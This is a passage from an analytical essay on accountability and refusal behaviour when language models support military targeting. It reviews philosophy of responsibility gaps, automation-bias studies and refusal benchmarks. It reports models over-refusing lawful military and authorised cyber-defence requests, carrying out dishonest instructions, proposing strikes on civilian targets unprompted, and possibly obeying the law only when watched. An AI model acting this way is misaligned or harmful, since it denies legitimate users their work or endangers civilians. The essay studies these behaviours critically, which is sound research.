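The models were more willing to help when a rule was defective, so they took some account of the defect. But more than half of the replies that withheld help on a defective rule had discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, so the models often recognised the problem and declined anyway. The human reviewers thought the judging model was too quick to find such discussion, so the real share may be lower.

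Refusing less didn't make a model better at telling defective rules from fair ones. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests against defective rules, but also with 33.5 percent of those against fair ones. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with only about 8 to 11 percent of requests against defective rules. Claude and Gemini made the distinction best, though no model made it well. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and newer ones may do better.

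The study doesn't directly test the soldier's duty. Pattison and colleagues asked models to help people evade rules, while obeying an unlawful order means breaking a rule that deserves protection. A model that refuses to help break any rule might well refuse, rightly, to help kill the survivors. Tests that present models directly with violations of the law of war are better evidence on the soldier's duty.

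But the findings suggest a problem for supporters of refusal. Suppose a private has orders to fire on peaceful protesters and asks a model how to avoid doing so without his sergeant noticing. A model that treats all disobedience as suspect might refuse to help him, and so work against the human check it was supposed to replace.

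## The case that responsibility is lost between person and model

Suppose the model neither refuses nor warns. It ranks the twelve sites, an officer approves the list, and a bomb hits the one that became a clinic two years ago. The officer says, perhaps truthfully, that the list looked fine and there was no time to check every site. The developer says, perhaps also truthfully, that the model only ranked what was in the database and a person made the decision.

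Some philosophers think nobody is to blame for deaths like these. They call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. If military models create such gaps, the White House can't deliver the clear accountability it promises, however obedient the model is. Other writers worry that the wrong person will be blamed.

### Control, knowledge and machines that learn

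The term comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from two conditions that most philosophers accept. People are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and can freely choose between alternatives based on those facts (the control condition).

With ordinary machines, we can use these conditions to decide whom to blame. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and the operator takes over responsibility for the results of using it. You are at fault if you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

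Matthias argues that machines that learn break this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's staff didn't tell the lift to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. So nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

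This argument applies only partly to the models in military use. The lift keeps learning after delivery, but when Claude ran on the Pentagon's networks, its weights stayed fixed until the department approved a new version. The Pentagon could therefore test the exact model its officers would use. But Matthias also points out that nobody can read what a neural network has learned the way they could read a list of rules. People have to infer it from tests, which can miss things.

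He adds that a person can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that handles too many variables too quickly. Either condition could apply to Maven on a busy day. In a footnote, he considers requiring a doctor to check every result from a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places without doctors who could do this. The Pentagon does have analysts and lawyers who could check results, if they get the time and the evidence.

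### Sparrow's killer robots

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, we would charge the pilot with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the aircraft does it.

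He first considers the programmers. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. If the weapon is truly autonomous, it can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Armed forces prefer to blame the commander. An officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed when he wrote. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. Sparrow thinks punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that moves us as human suffering does. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too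 young to bear the blame.

Sparrow thinks this makes the weapons wrong to use, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He argues that we owe this even to our enemies, and that their families are entitled to know who made the decision and why.

Sparrow's main argument depends on a machine that makes decisions for reasons of its own, and a program that ranks a list for an officer is far from that. But he briefly considers people who make the final decision. In his example, a fighter pilot fires at an icon that an AI system has wrongly marked as hostile. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible but doesn't really answer, which is a pity, because the pilot's situation is much closer to Maven than the killer robot is.

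### The officer who approves the list

The two conditions help here. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives an exact definition of control. Someone controls an outcome if there is an order they could give such that:

1. if they gave it, the outcome would happen in all relevantly similar situations;
2. if they didn't give it, the outcome wouldn't happen in any of them.

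The officer with the twelve sites passes this test, because his decision to approve the clinic or take it off the list determines whether aircraft bomb it. But he lacks knowledge, because he thinks the site is military.

Ignorance isn't always an excuse, though. A driver who was looking at his phone can't defend himself by saying he never saw the cyclist. So we need to ask whether the officer could have found out with reasonable effort.

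If an operator's screen shows that nobody has reviewed the record for eight years, and he has all afternoon, he is to blame. But if the model's summary leaves out the dates, he has a minute or two for each site, and his superiors have told him that others have already checked the records, he has a decent excuse. Much of the responsibility has then moved to the people who set his time limit, designed the summary without dates, and let the records go stale.

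There is a gap in responsibility only if all of them have good excuses too, which could happen. The database office may have asked for more staff and been turned down, the designer may have followed a specification, and the commander may have had good reason to hurry. Each may have done something slightly wrong, or nothing wrong, and the patients would still have died. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, and armies faced it long before they used computers.

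Nicholas Kreuder (2026), in *Dodging Blame*, applies the idea to software that only proposes targets, and sensibly points out that a gap can be large or small. He thinks that in principle the people who approved a strike, those who brought in the AI or those who built it are responsible, but that in practice it may be very hard to establish which. This problem of evidence may do as much damage as missing responsibility would, because, as Kreuder argues, law deters people partly by punishing them, and a court can't punish someone it can't identify.

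### Replies from those who deny the gap

Himmelreich uses his definition to argue that commanders are responsible even for autonomous weapons. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone doesn't control whether it bombs a particular group of soldiers, but he does control whether anybody faces that risk, because the drone wouldn't be there without his order. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to help make the commander responsible.

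This is a good reply to Sparrow, but it helps less with the case of the officer and the clinic, because the officer lacks knowledge and Himmelreich deliberately sets the knowledge condition aside.

A similar argument may apply to knowledge, however. Suppose an audit finds that 2 percent of the records in a target database are out of date. A commander who approves 1,000 targets from it doesn't know which ones are wrong, but he should expect about 20 to be, so he can't say that the clinic came as a complete surprise. This argument holds only if someone has done the audit, and the GAO survey suggests that the Pentagon can't always count on such checks.

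By Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a machine did something for which nobody is responsible but for which a human would have been responsible. A human analyst who ranked the twelve sites from the same stale database would have been blameless, so the model hasn't opened a gap by taking her place. The model could open a gap if it invented a missile battery, or dropped a warning about the clinic from a report it was summarising, because we would blame an analyst for either. The worry about gaps therefore applies mainly to the model's own mistakes, and much less to mistakes it passes on.

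Other critics fill the responsibility gap in different ways. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the system does. This answers part of Sparrow's complaint about fairness, since the person volunteers. It would also give a general a strong reason to find out how often the system is wrong before agreeing. But it would be strange to punish a volunteer who did nothing wrong, and the victims' families might reasonably feel that they had been given someone to blame without an explanation of what happened.

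Daniel Tigard goes further and argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology doesn't create a gap. On his view, holding people responsible is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. He may well be right in the long run, since people do adapt their practices, but that is little comfort to the families of people killed before then.

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He separates being answerable from being blameworthy. On his account, you are answerable for a harm if you caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if you did everything right.

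Kiener's main example is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and what care he took, and he owes them an answer. Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this as a form of moral responsibility, and he doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument.

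In the clinic case, Kiener's account would make many people answerable: the officer who approved the site, the commander who ordered the strike, and those who kept the database, built the software and trained the model. All of them arguably contributed, and all had some duty to prevent such mistakes. The families would be owed several answers but would probably get none, because the records are secret and each person can point to the others. Kiener thinks the difficulty lies in dealing with so many responsible people in practice.

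The case for a responsibility gap in the strict sense looks fairly weak for decision-support systems, because someone could usually have known better.

A few philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are always bad. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome them, because handing a terrible choice to a machine can spare people a burden. That may be attractive in a hospital with too few ventilators, but much less so in war, where the burden of killing helps restrain people.

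Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that responsibility must stay with the humans who decide to use force. But he adds that a commander can also do wrong by refusing to use AI. If a well-tested system would have spotted a clinic and the commander chose a slower human process that missed it, the commander must answer for that choice.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can shield it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the people inside. When something goes wrong, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and the machine and its designers keep their reputation.

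One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

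In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that the airline hadn't yet replaced sensors that the manufacturer knew could freeze, that the pilots had flown mostly automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand, and that neither of them could feel what the other was doing with the controls.

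American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying a computer does. People who use Maven could be held responsible in a similar way, because they formally make the decisions. If a model's summary is misleading, the person who clicked "approve" is the easiest one to blame.

Elish doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. She thinks operators are most at risk of being blamed straight after a well-publicised accident.

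She picked her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common crumple zones are. The operators in them also made real mistakes. She accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to save the aircraft, but argues that we should look beyond the operators' mistakes.

Experiments on blame lend her some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants put more of the blame on that one, whether human or machine. They blamed the machine less when both had made errors.

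If the model ranked a clinic too high as a target and the officer approved the strike without catching the error, both would have made mistakes. If people judge wars as they judge car crashes, they will blame the software too little. But most people know far less about approving targets than about driving, and they may be quicker to suspect AI in a war. After the strike on the school in Minab, much of the public argument was about whether AI had picked the target, a question that can protect commanders from blame.

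### From deciding to ratifying

Woodcock and Dorsey focus on how systems like Maven change the work of the people around them. They think asking whether the AI made the mistake misses most of the problem.

Woodcock and Dorsey describe three changes. The software sorts information faster, so people have less time for each decision. It can handle thousands of possible targets, so people have more decisions to make. And people hand over some of their thinking to the system, because it presents its results in fluent language on a clean screen, which hides the layers of processing and the age of the data. People still formally make every decision, but according to Woodcock and Dorsey, they increasingly spend their time "ratifying outputs" instead of examining the intelligence themselves.

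Woodcock and Dorsey defend friction, meaning anything that slows the process down, because they think people verify, doubt and make legal assessments in those pauses. Engineers usually try to remove friction. An analyst who has to ring another office for a file may hear on the phone that it is old, but if the software fetches the file in a second, the analyst doesn't make that call.

On this view, commanders still answer for what they knew or should have known, but it becomes harder to trace who had which information and who ignored it. If every headquarters works at the speed AI allows, people may also start to judge a "reasonable" commander by what is possible at that speed, and forgive mistakes that a slower commander would have caught.

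The argument is plausible, but Woodcock and Dorsey offer no observations of officers at work. They infer what happens in a targeting cell from the software's design, the number of targets and general research on automation. Some friction is also pure waste, like the time analysts spent collecting data by hand before Maven.

If the software saves a planner six hours, the planner can use them to verify twelve sites or to add another hundred to the target list. A former senior military official quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* expects planners to add targets, because a few weeks into any war commanders have worked through the ones they had and demand more. Using the time that way is a choice about tempo, and the people who make it can answer for it.

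In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Jamie Freestone argues that ordinary language is ambiguous and depends heavily on context, which is why armies train people to use standard phrases and read orders back. He recommends against using language models for tasks that require a lot of trust, but thinks they are relatively safe for low-stakes work such as summarising. In targeting, though, a summary may be all the commander reads, which makes summarising high-stakes work.

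### When people trust machines too much or too little

Woodcock and Dorsey's argument relies on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's output when it is right, is called algorithm aversion, and people have died because of both mistakes.

In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to an error in an automated system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default.

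People can also err by rejecting a system's correct output. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

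That makes the warning sound clearer than it was. The Pentagon's investigation found that the ship's data showed an aircraft climbing and broadcasting a civilian code, while crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. But the large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to work that out from successive altitude readings. A rule that people should always trust their own judgement over the machine wouldn't have saved the airliner, because the system had the right information and the crew didn't absorb it.

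To find out who makes which mistake, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be and measured how much participants knew about AI.

In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also affected how much they relied on it. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers worse at judging a model's advice if it makes them feel confident without teaching them where the model fails.

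Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to do this task differently. In the later study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same experiment to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified the target alone, got advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Of these cadets, 236 finished, and the researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

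The cadets showed less of both kinds of bias and were better at trusting the algorithm when they should. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it.

This is encouraging, and some of the best evidence available on military users. But the cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and may have been more interested in AI than those who didn't take part. The public had also answered the questions about two years earlier, when chatbots were less familiar, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

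The cadets also had to commit to their own answer before they saw the algorithm's. An officer who opens Maven and finds a ranked list has formed no view of the sites and may have nothing to compare the list with. Answering first probably helps people resist bad advice, so the experiment shows how well people do with a safeguard that Maven's users may not have.

Better software won't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users who see a model get 99 answers right come to think checking is a waste of time, so they are less likely to notice when the hundredth is wrong.

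Research on language models is also worrying. Washington Technology describes work from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". In work from Princeton, a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them any closer to the truth. Although these studies aren't about military staff, they are about models that write fluent prose, which Woodcock and Dorsey worry about and the aircraft experiments leave out.

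### Delegating dishonest work

In other experiments, people give a machine instructions instead of taking its advice. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked participants to report the results of die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers, which gave them a reason to lie.

When people reported the die rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, about three-quarters were. When they only had to set a goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, just 12 to 16 percent were. People in this last group could ask for profit without having to tell the machine to lie.

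The researchers also studied how human agents and language models responded to instructions in ordinary language. People didn't always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of humans. Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases, even though they stood to earn money by doing so. The four language models, which included versions of GPT-4 and Claude, carried them out in a large majority of cases. The researchers could reduce the models' compliance by explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating, but usually couldn't eliminate it.

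The second result supports O'Keefe and colleagues' fear that replacing people with AI henchmen would remove a check. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

A commander who asks staff for "200 more targets by morning" hasn't told anybody to skip the checks. If the only way to reach 200 is to skip them, and a model does so without flagging it, the commander can sincerely say that he never ordered it. Köbis and colleagues found that many people take advantage of this kind of vagueness when they can make a little money from it. But they can still choose whether to be vague, so it's hard to see why vagueness should excuse them.

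### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

We can learn from these experiments how people tend to behave, but not how often officers approve bad targets because a model suggested them.

Cheating on a die roll is easier to forgive oneself for than bombing a clinic, and people might be far more careful with lives than with pocket money. But an officer also works under pressures that no university could ethically recreate, including exhaustion, fear for comrades and a superior who wants an answer now. The crew of the Vincennes were trained professionals, yet under stress they acted against what their screens showed. So we can't assume that the danger is smaller in the field than in the laboratory.

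Most of the experiments also test one person making one choice, but a target passes through intelligence staff, weapons specialists, lawyers and a commander. If four people each independently missed a stale record half the time, all four would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. But their errors may not be independent. If they all read the same summary, they will all miss what it leaves out, and each may check less carefully because the others are checking too. In the worst case, the four would catch a stale record no more often than one person would.

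In a more useful experiment, researchers would give trained targeting teams realistic lists with a few out-of-date records hidden in them. Some teams would use a language model's summary and others the original files, and the researchers would vary the time available and whether the screen showed when someone last checked each record. Commanders would learn how many errors their staff catch, and would find it harder to plead ignorance afterwards.

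The developers don't seem to have this information. According to Washington Technology, one Anthropic official's main worry was that the company hadn't validated its model for compiling target lists. The Pentagon could run the test itself, using its own staff and old target lists, and publish the error rates without revealing any targets.

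## Can refusals tell unlawful requests from lawful ones?

If officers sometimes miss a model's mistakes, a model that refuses unlawful requests could be a useful extra check, provided it still helps with lawful ones. For example, it should refuse to help kill shipwrecked survivors but still help plan a night attack on a barracks. Most models in published tests refused requests for obvious war crimes, but many also refused a lot of lawful military questions.

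### Two kinds of error

A model can err by refusing lawful requests (false refusal) or by helping with unlawful ones (wrongful compliance).

Testing whether a model refuses unlawful requests doesn't measure whether it also refuses lawful ones, so a test needs both kinds. A program that refuses everything would get a perfect score on 300 requests for war crimes, even though it can't tell a crime from a routine task. A program that answers everything would likewise get a perfect score on 300 lawful questions.

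Such tests are rare. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, complains that most safety benchmarks count every refusal as a success. Campbell works for Scale AI, which sells AI planning tools to the Pentagon and so has a commercial interest in models that answer. The complaint is still fair, and EdgeRunner makes the opposite mistake by counting every refusal in its tests as a failure.

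### Questions written by veterans

EdgeRunner's most trustworthy test has 221 questions, which US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. Their main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. FitzGerald and colleagues asked the veterans for realistic, common questions that a model was likely to treat as unsafe. They tested 31 public models on these questions and sorted the replies into answers, refusals, deflections, blanks and statements that the model lacked the information.

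The researchers limited the judging to replies that contained a typical refusal phrase, because a model that judged every reply often marked full answers as refusals, apparently when the violent content triggered its own safety training. Three different judging models agreed with each other at least 98.6 percent of the time, but the researchers haven't yet measured how well the judges agree with people.

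| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

These results don't match the companies' reputations. Anthropic is known for caution and xAI for answering what others won't, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered slightly more of the questions than Grok 4. With only 221 questions, a gap that small could be chance, but the results don't show Grok 4 to be more willing. Results also varied widely within one company. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58 percent of the questions when it replied straight away and 17 percent when it reasoned first.

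GPT-5.2's result makes the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" easier to understand. Whatever officials meant by "minimal", they had a real problem if the OpenAI models they had tried behaved similarly.

The percentages don't measure how often models would refuse a soldier on an ordinary day, because the veterans deliberately chose questions that models tend to refuse. Newer models have replaced all four in the table, and the versions on military networks may behave differently. EdgeRunner benefits when rival models look unusable, and it keeps the 221 questions private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. But it also published the embarrassing result that its own 20-billion-parameter military model answered just 3 percent of the questions before the company worked on its refusals.

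The researchers counted answers without checking whether they were right, so a model that gave a made-up range for a missile would get the same credit as one that gave the correct range.

FitzGerald and colleagues write in a closing statement that military models should keep many safety behaviours and lose only those that stop soldiers from doing their mission. That is a sensible aim, but their tests don't measure whether a model meets it.

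### Requests for war crimes

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, ran the opposite test, using unlawful requests. They wrote 322 short prompts asking for help in breaking humanitarian law, based on the 161 customary rules compiled by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One asks how to disguise fighters as civilians. They gave the prompts to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025, and three other models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

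Every model refused most of the 322 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 98.8 percent, and Mistral Large refused the fewest, at 88.8 percent. So models of that generation could usually recognise a war crime when someone described it plainly.

Some of these "refusals" were answers. One prompt asks whether "we" can flog prisoners to deter others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that this isn't permitted and explained why. The researchers counted the reply as a refusal, although it correctly answered a question about the law. It is far more useful to a soldier than OpenAI's o3-mini's reply to the same prompt, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an explanation for 80 percent of the prompts and o3-mini for only 8 percent.

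Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the perfect score, answered only 65.5 percent of the harmless prompts, according to the paper's discussion. These were apparently the lawful counterparts of the 322, questions that someone who wanted to obey the law would ask, such as how troops can clearly distinguish themselves from civilians. Mavi and colleagues give this figure for only one model, so we can't tell whether the other models' high scores also came with many unanswered harmless prompts.

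They also found a simple way to reduce false refusals, at least in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they added standing instructions that listed what humanitarian and human rights law forbids and requires, the model answered 94.4 percent of the harmless prompts. It still refused nearly all the unlawful ones, and now explained its refusals.

When a prompt mixed a crime with a technical task, such as writing a program for a drone that attacks hospitals, the models objected, but some still supplied part of the code. The prompts were also blunt, as the researchers acknowledge. A staff officer is unlikely to write "regardless of potential harm to civilians" in a request, so the results are weak evidence of how models would respond to officers who leave out the incriminating details.

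Obvious requests are also easy to recognise as a test. Hernandez Delgado worries that models may obey the law only when someone is watching, and proposes a legal benchmark to test whether their compliance depends on context. None of the refusal tests described here checks for this.

### Legal knowledge and refusals

A model might refuse the wrong requests because it doesn't know the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of the law with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, Marine Corps training material on the rules of engagement, and a military ethics regulation. One question is about the legal limits on an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians.

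The models' average scores ranged from 81 percent for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. They were better at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing one value against another. But each question had only three options, and choosing the right rule from a list is much easier than noticing during a planning task that the rule applies.

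False refusals were very rare. Only six of the 21 models refused anything, and none refused more than 9 of the 519 questions, or 1.7 percent. Refusal rates in EdgeRunner's test were far higher, probably mostly because of the choice of questions. Johns and colleagues checked their questions by hand to remove violence, while EdgeRunner's veterans looked for subjects likely to trigger refusals. The models also ranked differently in the two tests. DeepSeek R1 answered more of EdgeRunner's questions than any other public model, but it refused seven of the questions about military rules, the second-highest number in that test. Because a model's refusal rate depends on the questions, a contract that sets a rate would have to specify the questions too.

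*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring refusals and legal judgement together. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models what a commander should do. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for judging the replies. A model's compliance score is the share of legal tests that its recommendations passed.

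| Model | Refused | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% |

Across the nine models Li and colleagues tested, those that refused more also tended to comply more with the law, with a correlation of about 0.7. This is probably because the larger models have had more safety training and also know more law. The paper's conclusion that refusals and legal compliance are "completely decoupled" is therefore too strong. But a buyer who wants lawful advice can't find it by choosing the model that refuses most. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and its advice was slightly less lawful when it did reply.

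The researchers' breakdown by region is better evidence that models refuse for the wrong reasons. All three closed models refused the scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, although the researchers had removed the names. No model refused any scenario from the former Soviet region, where the violence and the legal problems were comparable. If the models were refusing because the violence was unlawful, they should have treated the two regions similarly. The developers probably trained these models to be cautious about the Arab-Israeli conflict because it is politically controversial.

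When a model gave unlawful advice, it had usually failed to mention the legal limit, and it seldom identified a rule and then recommended breaking it. More refusal training wouldn't fix this, because a model has to recognize a limit before it can refuse on that basis. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent.

The compliance scores may be biased because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges, so these models helped to grade their own advice. Two of them came first and second. The experts' checklists limit how much a judge could favour its own advice, but judges that weren't being tested would have been better.

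### Unlawful acts that nobody requested

A model can also propose a crime without being asked for one. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had models play the governments of rival nations in 90 simulated crises. In each of 14 turns, a model picked three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

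Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The expected civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulated crises to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based these estimates on a few historical attacks on similar targets, so they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting real casualties.

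No user asked these models to do anything unlawful, so they had no unlawful request to refuse. GPT-4o refused nearly every explicit request for a war crime in the test by Mavi and colleagues, but it chose a civilian target itself in a third of these simulations. The two tests used different prompts, and a choice in a game isn't the same as advice to a commander. Still, a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a model's own proposals will be lawful.

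Half of the 30 actions on the menu were strikes, and Drinkall accepts that this could have made the models more aggressive. A planner using Maven would presumably not offer a refugee camp as an option, but could offer a list on which one of the military sites is really a clinic.

### Telling the model who is asking

Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that an officer who explains the job to a model can get more refusals, not fewer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders with permission to do the work. The study covered three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

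The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. That figure includes vague replies that would be called deflections in the terms used here, although Campbell's shorter account describes them all as outright refusals. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The rate varied widely by task. Models refused 44 percent of requests to make a system harder to attack and 34 percent of requests to analyse malicious software, but none to examine activity logs.

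The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which defenders said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of requests without such a statement. To check whether defenders simply explained themselves more when a request sounded bad, the researchers rewrote the requests without the statement. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent, so the statement itself seems to have caused much of the increase.

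Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with people trying to trick them. That would be a reasonable lesson for a public chatbot, because anybody can type "I'm authorised", but a bad one for a model on a military network, where the user has already logged in with a government identity.

In the study's most dramatic result, the models refused 50 percent of requests that contained both a statement of authority and a word associated with attacks, such as "exploit". But the published percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both, so this result is weaker than it looks. The main comparison uses roughly 135 requests with a statement of authority, which is enough to take seriously but not enough to determine the size of the effect.

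Requests with attack-related terms got 2.7 times as many refusals as those without, but the presence of such terms or a claim of authority barely helped the researchers predict which requests the models would refuse. A measure of each request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better, so the models were apparently reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests. This is a problem for soldiers as well as network defenders, because a lawful plan to attack a barracks closely resembles an unlawful plan to attack a hospital.

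Campbell and colleagues want the system to pass the user's authority to the model as verified information, separate from the text of the request. An army could do this easily enough, because it knows who its users are. Verification would reduce doubt about who is asking, but an authorised officer can still ask for something illegal.

### How many refusals would be right?

Because unlawful requests are presumably rare, a refusal is much weaker evidence that a request is unlawful than it seems. Suppose again that a model receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them unlawful, and that it refuses 95 percent of the unlawful ones. The share of its refusals that are right then depends on how many of the 990 lawful requests it also refuses.

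The share of a model's refusals that are for unlawful requests measures how well its refusals tell unlawful requests from lawful ones. That share depends mostly on how many of the 990 lawful requests the model refuses.

| | If it refuses 40% of lawful requests | If it refuses 2% of lawful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful requests refused | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Lawful requests refused | 396 | 19.8 |
| All refusals | 405.5 | 29.3 |
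| Share of refusals that are right | 2.3% | 32% |

The model identifies unlawful requests equally well in both columns, but the share of its refusals that are correct rises from about one in 43 in the first column to about one in three in the second.

A supporter of refusal might accept the false refusals in the first column, since a false refusal often wastes only a few minutes, while helping to kill survivors ends lives. But refusals protect people only if users take them seriously. An officer who has seen dozens of pointless refusals will probably assume the next one is pointless too, and will reword the request or try another model. If one refusal in three is right, the officer has good reason to stop and consider each one.

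Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every unlawful prompt but failed to answer about 34 percent of the harmless ones. If it did the same with these 1,000 requests, and we count every failure to answer as a refusal, about 3 percent of its refusals would be of unlawful requests. With the added legal instructions, the share would rise to about 15 percent.

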